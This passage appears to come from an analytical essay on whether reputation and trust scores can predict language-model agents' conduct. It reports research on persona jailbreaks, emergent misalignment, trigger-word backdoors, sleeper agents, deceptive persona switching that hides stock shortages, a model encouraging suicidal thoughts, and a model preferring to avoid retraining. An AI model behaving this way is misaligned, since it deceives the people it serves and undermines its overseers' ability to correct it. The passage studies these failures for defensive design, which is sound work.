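Besides giving a base model a script, developers now train it further on conversations in which an assistant behaves as they want, a stage called post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training selects and refines one of the characters the model can already play, which they call the Assistant. In their view, users mostly interact with the Assistant, and its traits largely determine how the product behaves.

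If they are right, a buyer can learn more than a success rate from a record. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, give the example that Claude prefers not to answer harmful questions, so one can predict that it would also prefer to avoid being retrained to answer them. Similarly, if the supplier's agent always reports its own mistakes on small orders, a buyer might expect it to be honest about a large order.

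The persona selection model partly agrees with both accounts. The language model can still play other characters, but in most contexts the Assistant has nearly all the weight in the formula above. A track record then predicts behaviour well across those contexts, but poorly wherever something displaces the Assistant.

One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences affect what the model writes even when it is writing as the user. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose its next task. Heads meant calculating the odds of a dice roll, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task. The underlying base model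 typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

This is a problem for a pure role-play account, because nothing in the user's message makes heads more likely than tails. A defender can reply that Shanahan and colleagues were describing base models, which passed this test. Post-trained models also behave much like base models when the text doesn't look like a conversation. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file.

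Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's traits explain everything an assistant does. At one extreme, the underlying model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only as a mask. At the other, it has no goals and works like a neutral simulation in which the Assistant is the only agent. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and its developer trains it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, which would mislead the user even though neither character lies. A supplier's agent could learn to hide stock shortages in the same way, and its character would still pass a test of honesty.

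A sceptic might also object that persona selection can explain any behaviour, because there is always some character who would have acted that way. Researchers can test the account more easily if they can identify the active character without looking at the behaviour they want to explain.

### Measuring the character inside a model

In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. They called these directions persona vectors. Each vector is the model's average activity when it shows a trait minus its average activity when it doesn't. Adding the vector to the model's activity strengthens the trait. According to Marks and colleagues, training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt can move a model along the same vectors.

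Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for traits that hold across situations in a model with 8 billion parameters. For each of five traits, they used 500 pairs of reactions, both responding to the same situation. One internal feature was active in 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the careless ones. When they reworded all the reactions, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature was not just detecting particular words. Strengthening or weakening the selected features also changed the model's choices in a separate set of situations. The model therefore has something like an adjustable setting for conscientiousness, but the study doesn't show that the setting stays the same when circumstances change, such as when an agent receives a large order.

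Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far a model moves from its usual character. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. Each role answered 240 questions under five different prompts, and the researchers averaged the model's activity over the replies that fitted the role. The main difference between these averages ran from fantastical characters at one end to professional ones at the other, and it was very similar in all three models. The models' ordinary replies lay close to the professional end. The axis is a simple subtraction:

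Assistant Axis = average activity in ordinary replies − average activity across the roles

The position of any new reply along this axis is a single number, and a higher number means the model is closer to its default.

A deliberate attack can easily displace the default Assistant persona. When a prompt told the models to play a character likely to cooperate with a harmful request, they gave harmful replies 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent without the role. This is the best argument against calling the default a stable character, since a few sentences can remove it. However, the people who write such prompts are trying to displace the Assistant, which an honest buyer has no reason to do.

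Ordinary conversations are a fairer test for a buyer. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in four kinds of conversation, running 100 of each kind with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed near their default when the user wanted help with coding or writing. They moved away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one case, a model eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

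An order for goods, large or small, resembles the practical, clearly defined requests that kept the models near their default. But none of the four kinds of conversation was a negotiation, so the experiment can't show whether a dispute over 200,000 dollars would move the models away from that default.

The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than the model's previous position. If so, a plain request after a heated exchange could return the model to its default. The figures may partly reflect the topic, because the messages came from four very different kinds of conversation.

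A model's distance from its default Assistant persona also helps to predict its behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave each of several models 2,750 opening exchanges in different roles and followed each exchange with 440 harmful questions. The further a model was from its default in the opening exchange, the more often it gave a harmful reply to the question that followed. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Distance alone is an incomplete guide, because a model playing a demon does more harm than one playing an angel, even though the two roles are about equally far from the Assistant.

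A supplier with access to its model's internal activity could prevent some of this drift. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position, τ, and corrected the activity whenever it fell below it:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activity, *v* is the axis (scaled to length 1) and ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position on the axis. If the minimum is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2 units of *v* to raise it to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. In two models, this method cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering their scores on four tests of ability.

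Lu and colleagues describe post-training as tying a model only loosely to its default persona. Some models may be tied more tightly than others. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports, describes a Mistral model whose behaviour changed drastically with the persona in its prompt and a Claude Haiku model whose behaviour stayed stable. Case reports can't show how common either pattern is.

### Narrow training, broad changes

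Training can change a model's default behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and no explanation. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o judged the answers. The trained model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. For example, it suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. With GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50 per cent. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

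Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for instance to use in teaching. This suggests that the effect came from what the code implied about the assistant's intentions. Persona selection is a possible explanation, since someone who secretly plants security flaws is probably malicious in other ways too. Other researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after such training and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Betley and colleagues still regard the cause as an open question.

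If an agent's traits are linked in this way, honest conduct in one kind of task is some evidence of honesty in others. But a supplier could damage all of these traits at once by retraining its agent for one narrow task, and the buyer's record would then describe a character that no longer existed. Inspecting the training data might not reveal the risk. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can become misaligned when trained on number sequences produced by a misaligned model, even after researchers remove numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

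The new character can also depend on context. The GPT-4o model gave more misaligned answers when it had to write them in a format resembling code. Some trained models misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular word. A buyer whose orders never included that word would see a spotless record, however many orders it placed. Further training on a small number of harmless examples greatly reduces the misalignment.

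Developers use the same kind of generalisation to build a character on purpose. Anthropic has written a constitution that describes the character it wants Claude to have. Marks and colleagues warn that small choices in training can have wider effects. For example, training a model to keep its instructions secret by claiming it has none may make it more willing to lie in general, so it is safer to train it to say that it can't reveal them. They also cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the training text made the model behave better. Training may also shape beliefs, according to the title of *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026).

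### Telling a model who it is

If the prompt selects the character, changing what a model is told about its identity should change its behaviour. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested this by telling ChatGPT that it was Gemini or Claude, and telling Gemini that it was ChatGPT or Claude. In word-association tests, the models favoured whichever name the prompt gave them, even when it was false. A stable attachment to their real identity would have persisted. However, the result concerns attitudes to the names of AI products, which could change without a model becoming less honest.

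Giving a model a name can also prompt behaviour it learned only from descriptions. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on text that repeatedly described an assistant called Pangolin as answering in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of this. A supplier that renames its agent may therefore also change how it behaves.

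### Stable responses to situations

A third possibility is that an agent behaves differently from one situation to the next, but in a lasting pattern of its own. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed this for people in 1995. As *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) explains, they described personality with "if … then" rules, such as "if this person is under stress, then they become anxious". Two children may be aggressive equally often, one when an adult scolds him and the other when a friend teases him, and an average would not show the difference between them.

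The table illustrates such a pattern with invented delivery rates for two suppliers' agents. Each agent's orders are divided at random into two halves.

| | Routine order | Order after a complaint | Large order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C, first half | 98% | 78% | 95% |
| Agent C, second half | 97% | 80% | 94% |
| Agent D, first half | 97% | 95% | 79% |
| Agent D, second half | 98% | 94% | 79% |

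With equal numbers of each kind of order, both agents deliver 90 per cent overall, but C is reliably worse after a complaint and D is reliably worse with large orders. These differences could have been noise if the rates had varied as much between the halves as they do between the columns. A buyer with the full table would give the large order to C, while a buyer that had placed only routine orders would have no reason to prefer either.

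To find such a pattern, researchers need to run several agents repeatedly in each of the same situations, with a fixed configuration. They can then subtract each agent's average and each situation's average from the results, and check whether what remains is similar in both halves of the runs. This takes a lot of data. A standard statistical test would need about 65 large orders per agent to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between 95 and 79 per cent.

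Some experiments with economic games suggest stable patterns of behaviour. In Han and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, for instance, Gemini's level of cooperation varied with the scale of the payoffs but was repeatable at each scale.

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, propose a similar test for simulated people, which companies use to try out surveys and advertisements. They divide a person's behaviour into stable traits, the identity that a context calls up (such as parent or employee) and the situation itself. In their tests, simulated people with a fixed written profile behaved almost the same in every situation, much more so than real people. The systems showed at most a trace of the responses that distinguish one person from another. The test measures how well a model imitates particular people, not whether it has a pattern of its own, but the result suggests that a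 supplier can't give its agent a distinctive pattern simply by writing a detailed persona into the prompt.

The main difficulty with "if … then" patterns is that past responses don't cover new situations. A buyer could know exactly how an agent responds to routine orders, late payments and complaints, and still not know how it would respond to its first order of 200,000 dollars. However, a few general rules may account for many of the patterns. In the ContextAdapt experiment, for example, a single tendency to disclose more at high stakes could explain why the models' honesty and confidentiality changed in opposite directions. Such a rule can predict conduct in a new situation, but researchers could discover it only because they had tested the models at both low and high stakes.

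## Whether trust scores can be adapted to such agents

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents because it depends on eight conditions that hold for people but not for these agents. They attribute this to four features of the agents: their parts can be replaced, their persona can be changed, their memory can be detached, and they can easily be copied. The first three columns of the table below summarise this argument. The last column shows what a buyer needs if it only wants to use its own dealings with a supplier to forecast that supplier's conduct.

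| Condition | What it means | Features said to break it | Needed for a buyer's own forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party stays the same | Replaceable parts, cheap copying | Yes |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Changeable persona, replaceable parts | Yes |
| Repeated dealings | The same parties meet again | Changeable persona, replaceable parts | Yes |
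| Memory | The rated party and its community remember | Detachable memory, cheap copying | Only the buyer's |
| Observability | Others can find out what happened | Changeable persona, replaceable parts | Only by the buyer |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad name hurts | Detachable memory, cheap copying | No |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Replaceable parts, cheap copying | No |
| Social learning | Others see the punishment and behave better | Detachable memory, cheap copying | No |

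Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the human body, which persists, suffers and can't be duplicated. They compare an agent to a person with dissociative identity disorder, who has several distinct personality states. A credit score is recorded under the person's name, but the person may be in a different state when they next borrow than when they earned the score.

### Prediction and deterrence

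A reputation can help others predict someone's conduct and give that person a reason to behave well. A buyer can use a delivery van's service record to forecast how often it will break down, although penalties can't deter a van. Similarly, the records of language-model agents may still predict what they do even if sanctions don't deter them.

Hu and colleagues rely on other researchers' studies for their claim about prediction, and the available measurements support a weaker one. Gemini's cooperation rate hardly changed when Han and colleagues repeated their prisoner's dilemma at the same payoff scale, and three models refused to trade on an illegal tip however the scenario was worded. But in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, a model's own record only weakly predicted its behaviour under new conditions. Some agents therefore seem to behave consistently while their configuration and the kind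 of task stay the same, but this consistency often fails when either changes.

Hu and colleagues also cite a proof that if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. The proof shows that some order form would make a supplier's agent misbehave, but not how often the agent will receive such a form. Their argument is stronger for models that behave well until they meet a particular trigger, because a clean record is then misleading rather than just imprecise. Human sellers who wait for a large order before cheating cause the same problem.

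They point out that punishing a model doesn't change its weights. If its prompt describes time in a "virtual jail", the model may write contrite sentences, but the punishment has no further effect once the operator clears the context. However, a penalty can deter an agent without causing remorse if the agent acts differently when its prompt mentions the penalty. Deposits sharply reduced cheating in Lei and colleagues' simulated market, whereas the weaker threat of being recognised had little effect in Erlei and Meub's.

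Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, let agents write assessments of themselves and others, pass on gossip and drop partners they distrusted. Cooperation lasted in a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing game and an investment game, but collapsed when the system was removed. Hu and colleagues reply that it worked because the agents had persistent identities and stable configurations, and nobody tried to manipulate the system. Those conditions do limit the result, but the agents had no bodies, so a reputation system can apparently sustain cooperation without physical suffering. Part of the effect may have come from agents avoiding bad partners, which works even if the threat of a bad reputation deters no one.

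### Companies, operators and better models

Companies have reputations but no bodies. Hu and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to the people behind a company: shareholders can lose money, executives can face prosecution and employees can lose their jobs. The same answer applies to a supplier's agent, which also has people behind it.

They accept that holding the operator accountable works for today's services, whose operators can be identified. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, leaving a person to take the blame for decisions they barely understood or controlled. It would fail completely for an agent with no owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own computing. One proposal they discuss is the "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that people own and AI systems run, so that there is always a responsible owner. The purchasing agent's supplier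 is an ordinary company with an address and assets, so the buyer can still sue it.

Hu and colleagues argue that even if better training makes an agent's persona more stable, as it may, operators can still swap the agent's parts, edit its memory or copy it. They add that good training is a property of a particular configuration, not of the agent as a whole. An obvious fix would be to attach the track record to the configuration.

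### A new record for each configuration

Hu and colleagues propose a version of this fix as one of the controls they would use instead of reputation. They would tie an agent's identity cryptographically to its configuration, so that any change to its model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation.

Zhang and colleagues propose to compute an agent's identity as

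identity = H(program, configuration, responsible user, random number)

where H is a hash function, which turns its input into a short code that changes if any part of the input does. The configuration can include the model weights, the prompt template, tool permissions and a safety policy. The agent proves at startup that it is running what its operator registered, and a dispute can require stronger proof about one particular exchange. In a prototype, producing a proof took about 40 to 50 seconds for small amounts of data and three minutes for 16 kilobytes. Checking one took less than a tenth of a second, so the supplier would bear nearly all the cost.

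Zhang and colleagues do not include memory in their examples of what makes up an agent's configuration, although it can change the agent's behaviour considerably. But if memory counts as configuration and the supplier's agent saves a note after every order, a strict rule resets its record each time, and its Beta forecast never rises above 0.67. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that configuration binding has a "granularity problem" and do not resolve it.

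Restarting the record can keep an agent from ever building a long enough one, even if only a change of model triggers a restart. The purchasing agent needs a clean record of 32 orders. If it orders weekly and changes occur at the rates that Chauvin and colleagues detected, a new record has a 62 per cent chance of reaching 32 orders before the next change at one hosting company and a 27 per cent chance at the other.

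*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that a version change should cancel earlier evidence and require the agent to prove itself again. The supplier could test the new version on a standard set of trial orders instead of waiting months for real ones. If the supplier ran both versions on the same trials and found no difference, the buyer would have a reason to keep part of the old record.

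### A separate record for each kind of task

*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) argues that an agent is not equally trustworthy at every task, and proposes replacing a single trust score with one for each skill. Similarly, Ren and colleagues label every reputation with the scenario and the agent's role in it.

The cost is that each record becomes much shorter. Suppose an agent has completed 60 orders without a failure, five in each of 12 contexts. Pooling them gives, at 95 per cent confidence,

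highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 5 per cent

while five orders in a single context give

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45 per cent

If the buyer wants 95 per cent confidence that all 12 limits hold at once, each limit rises to about 67 per cent. Lowering the limit for each context to 5 per cent, at the original level of confidence, would take 59 clean orders per context, or 708 in total.

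The pooled figure looks much better only because it limits the average failure rate over an equal mix of the 12 contexts, rather than the rate in each context. An agent that failed 45 per cent of the time in one context and never in the others would average 3.75 per cent, well within the limit.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a network with five fields of work, without using language models as participants. Attackers earned a good reputation by generating code, then moved to security reviews and gave bad service. The table shows how often the attack succeeded under different ways of choosing a provider.

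| Method | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 21.8% |
| One score for all fields | 37.6% |
| Separate score for each field | 21.6% |
| Linked scores, with deposits that cheats forfeit | 2.9% |
| The same, but no forfeits | 33.3% |

A single score was worse than choosing at random, because attackers kept their good reputation when they moved to the new field. Separate scores removed that harm but did no better than chance. Most of the improvement in the fourth row came from the forfeited deposits, and that system wrongly flagged 55 per cent of honest participants. Zhang and colleagues say its thresholds are not ready for real use.

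### Borrowing evidence from other tasks and agents

A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling all the evidence and keeping 12 separate records, because evidence from one context counts partly in another. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* warns that this sharing also makes reputation laundering possible.

Suppose the buyer counts each small order as a quarter of a large one. After 40 clean small orders, the forecast for a large order is 11/12, or 0.917, which is above the break-even rate even though the agent has never handled a large order. If the agent then keeps the money for a large order without delivering, the forecast falls to 11/13, or 0.846. Another 36 clean small orders bring it back to break-even. Giving small orders less weight would make this harder, but would also make an honest supplier's record less useful.

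Zhang and colleagues try to limit laundering by letting trust carry over more between similar fields and by penalising agents that behave well in some fields and badly in others. In their simulation, removing either rule made almost no difference. They point out that code generation and security review are closely related, so the similarity rule had little to change in this test.

The buyer can also use evidence from other agents in the same situation. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, this was usually a better guide than a model's own record. Suppose suppliers' agents deliver 90 per cent of large orders on average, and the buyer gives that average the weight of 20 orders. Its first forecast for this supplier is then 0.90, and two clean large orders raise it to the break-even rate of 20/22. The buyer would need nine such orders if it started from 0.5.

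To calculate an agent's trust score, the buyer needs other buyers' data, which could be false. Agents that run on the same model may also fail together, so their records are not independent.

### Detecting a change from the outcomes

A buyer that isn't told that an agent has changed can look for a change point, the moment when the agent's success rate shifted. This method keeps the whole record until something suggests a change, whereas a forgetting factor continuously discounts old outcomes.

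Suppose the buyer restarts the record whenever two failures fall within ten consecutive orders. If each order fails independently with probability *q*, the average number of orders before an alarm is

average wait = (1/q) × (1 + 1 / (1 − (1 − q)^9))

| True delivery rate | Average orders before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 96% | 106 |
| 85% | 15 |
| 80% | 11 |

An agent that still delivers 96 per cent of its orders will therefore lose its good record about once every 106 orders. If its rate drops to 80 per cent, the buyer finds out after about 11 orders. The two or three failures before then cost only a few hundred dollars if every order is small. But if the large order is the first one after the change, the alarm comes too late to protect it.

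The buyer could reduce this risk by placing ten small orders just before the large one. If the delivery rate had dropped to 80 per cent, all ten would succeed only 11 per cent of the time. These orders would not reveal a change that affects only large orders. A test based on outcomes can detect a change only after an order fails, but the supplier could tell the buyer about the new version before then.

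### Penalties, stakes and deposits

Several recent designs lower an agent's score more for a failure than they raise it for a success. *DynaTrust* (2026) does this to guard against sleeper agents, which behave well until something activates them. One confirmed malicious act can destroy an agent's score, and recovery takes many good interactions. This makes it hard for a sleeper agent to regain influence, but the score falls only after the first malicious act.

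*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) keeps five Beta scores for each agent, covering for instance its behaviour and its role, and multiplies each failure by a penalty, ω. If an agent's success rate is ρ, its score settles at

long-run score = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

With a penalty of 3, an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time scores 0.75. An agent that succeeds 96 per cent of the time scores 0.889, which is below the purchasing agent's break-even rate of 0.909, even though the agent's true success rate is above it. Such a score may work well as an alarm, but the buyer can no longer use it as a probability to calculate an expected gain.

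A fixed penalty is also the same however much a failure costs. Weighting outcomes by price accounts for this, but one large order can then outweigh hundreds of small ones. It seems better to count successes and failures separately for each order size, and to use the stakes only to decide what success rate is good enough.

A deposit can make up for an inadequate track record. Zhang and colleagues require an agent that attacks to forfeit at least as much of its deposit as it could gain from a single attack. If the supplier could keep 200,000 dollars by not delivering, and a cheat forfeits 80 per cent of its deposit, the deposit must be at least 250,000 dollars. At 10 per cent annual interest, tying up that sum for a month would cost the supplier about 2,100 dollars, which it would probably add to the price.

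The calculation assumes that the buyer can always prove it was cheated. If the buyer can prove this only half the time, the deposit has to be twice as large. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, attackers still earned a 9 per cent return when there was proof for a quarter of bad services, but lost 52 per cent when there was proof for half.

### Raising the limit in steps

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents more authority as they earn trust. An agent that has earned little trust works under mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of its transactions, while one with a strong reputation works with few checks. The paper notes that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The purchasing agent can guard against this by raising the cap only after successful orders close to the current limit.

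Suppose the buyer begins with a 200-dollar order and doubles the size after each success. Its first ten orders total 204,600 dollars and earn it 20,460 dollars. The eleventh is for about 200,000 dollars, so a default would cost about ten times its profit so far. Without the intermediate steps, the loss was more than 350 times the profit.

If the buyer wanted its earnings from earlier orders to cover a default at every stage, it would first have to place enough small orders to cover the first increase, and could then raise the order size by only about 10 per cent each time. Getting from 200 to 200,000 dollars would take about 73 increases and roughly 2 million dollars' worth of goods, which may be far more than this buyer needs. If the goods can be divided, it is cheaper to split the large order into ten deliveries of 20,000 dollars and pay for each only after the previous one has arrived.

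Raising the sum in steps also gives the buyer evidence about intermediate amounts, but an agent's conduct may not change smoothly with size. In the dictator game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less generous with 2,000 rupees than with either 200 or 200,000. A buyer that stopped testing at 2,000 would have underestimated its generosity at 200,000, and another agent could just as easily behave worse at the largest sum than at the smaller ones. An agent can also deliberately behave well at every earlier step so that it can default on the last.

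### A record for the operator

A record in the operator's name survives changes to the agent, because the operator chooses the model and writes the prompt. Sanctions are also more effective against an operator, which can lose money or customers. An operator that faces a lawsuit, for example, has a reason to test a new configuration before using it. However, an operator's overall delivery rate may be a poor guide to one agent. If an operator runs 100 equally busy agents, of which 99 deliver 97 per cent of their orders and one delivers half, its overall rate is still about 96.5 per cent.

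The operator's record is more useful for predicting whether its next change will do harm. The sample size for that prediction is the number of changes the buyer has seen, not the number of orders. If a supplier has changed its agent's model five times without a drop in deliveries, the chance that the next change causes a drop could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Thousands of orders between those changes would make the buyer more certain that each one was harmless, but the buyer would still have only five changes to judge from.

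An operator can escape a bad record by trading through a new company. Registering one costs more than opening an account, but perhaps much less than a $200,000 theft would bring in. Buyers therefore need to know who owns the company and whether they could recover their money from the owners.

### Tests with language-model agents

In Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, the secret saboteur kept the same model and instructions for 20 games. In their main setting, agents that used the Beta method gave the saboteur the lowest score in about 90 to 95 per cent of assessments. When the agents chose their own criteria, they did so in 75 to 98 per cent, depending on the model and the guidance.

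But the Beta scores were better at ranking the agents than at measuring how trustworthy they were. Honest agents scored 0.75 to 0.80, while the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 given to a stranger. The agents had reported far less bad evidence about the saboteur than good evidence about the others. A buyer could have used the scores to choose among these agents, but would have been badly wrong to read 0.5 as an even chance of good faith.

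*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reputation system that uses discounted Beta scores to steer messages away from unreliable agents. All the agents ran on the same commercial model, and some were prompted to mislead the others. With two truthful agents and three misleading ones, the group answered 83.0 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly with the reputation system and 33.3 per cent without it. With no misleading agents, it answered 88.2 per cent correctly with the system and 86.9 per cent without it.

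The reputation system also has a language model check each message for errors. The comparison doesn't separate this check from the scores, so some of the gain may have come from detecting bad answers rather than predicting them. Agents rewrote their own prompts as they worked, so their configurations were not completely fixed, but the model stayed the same and the misleading agents had misleading instructions from the start.

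In *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), Hu, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the critics of reputation) propose a Bayesian reputation score that takes context into account and discounts old behaviour. They ran every agent on Qwen3-8B and measured how well a separate module detected attacks and how quickly the system recorded them. They did not test whether the reputation scores predicted anything.

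Neither Sarker and colleagues nor Li and colleagues replaced the model behind an agent that had already earned a good score. BazaarBench's simulated market allows such a switch, so researchers could calculate each agent's score just before the switch, then count how many trades the score takes to become accurate again.
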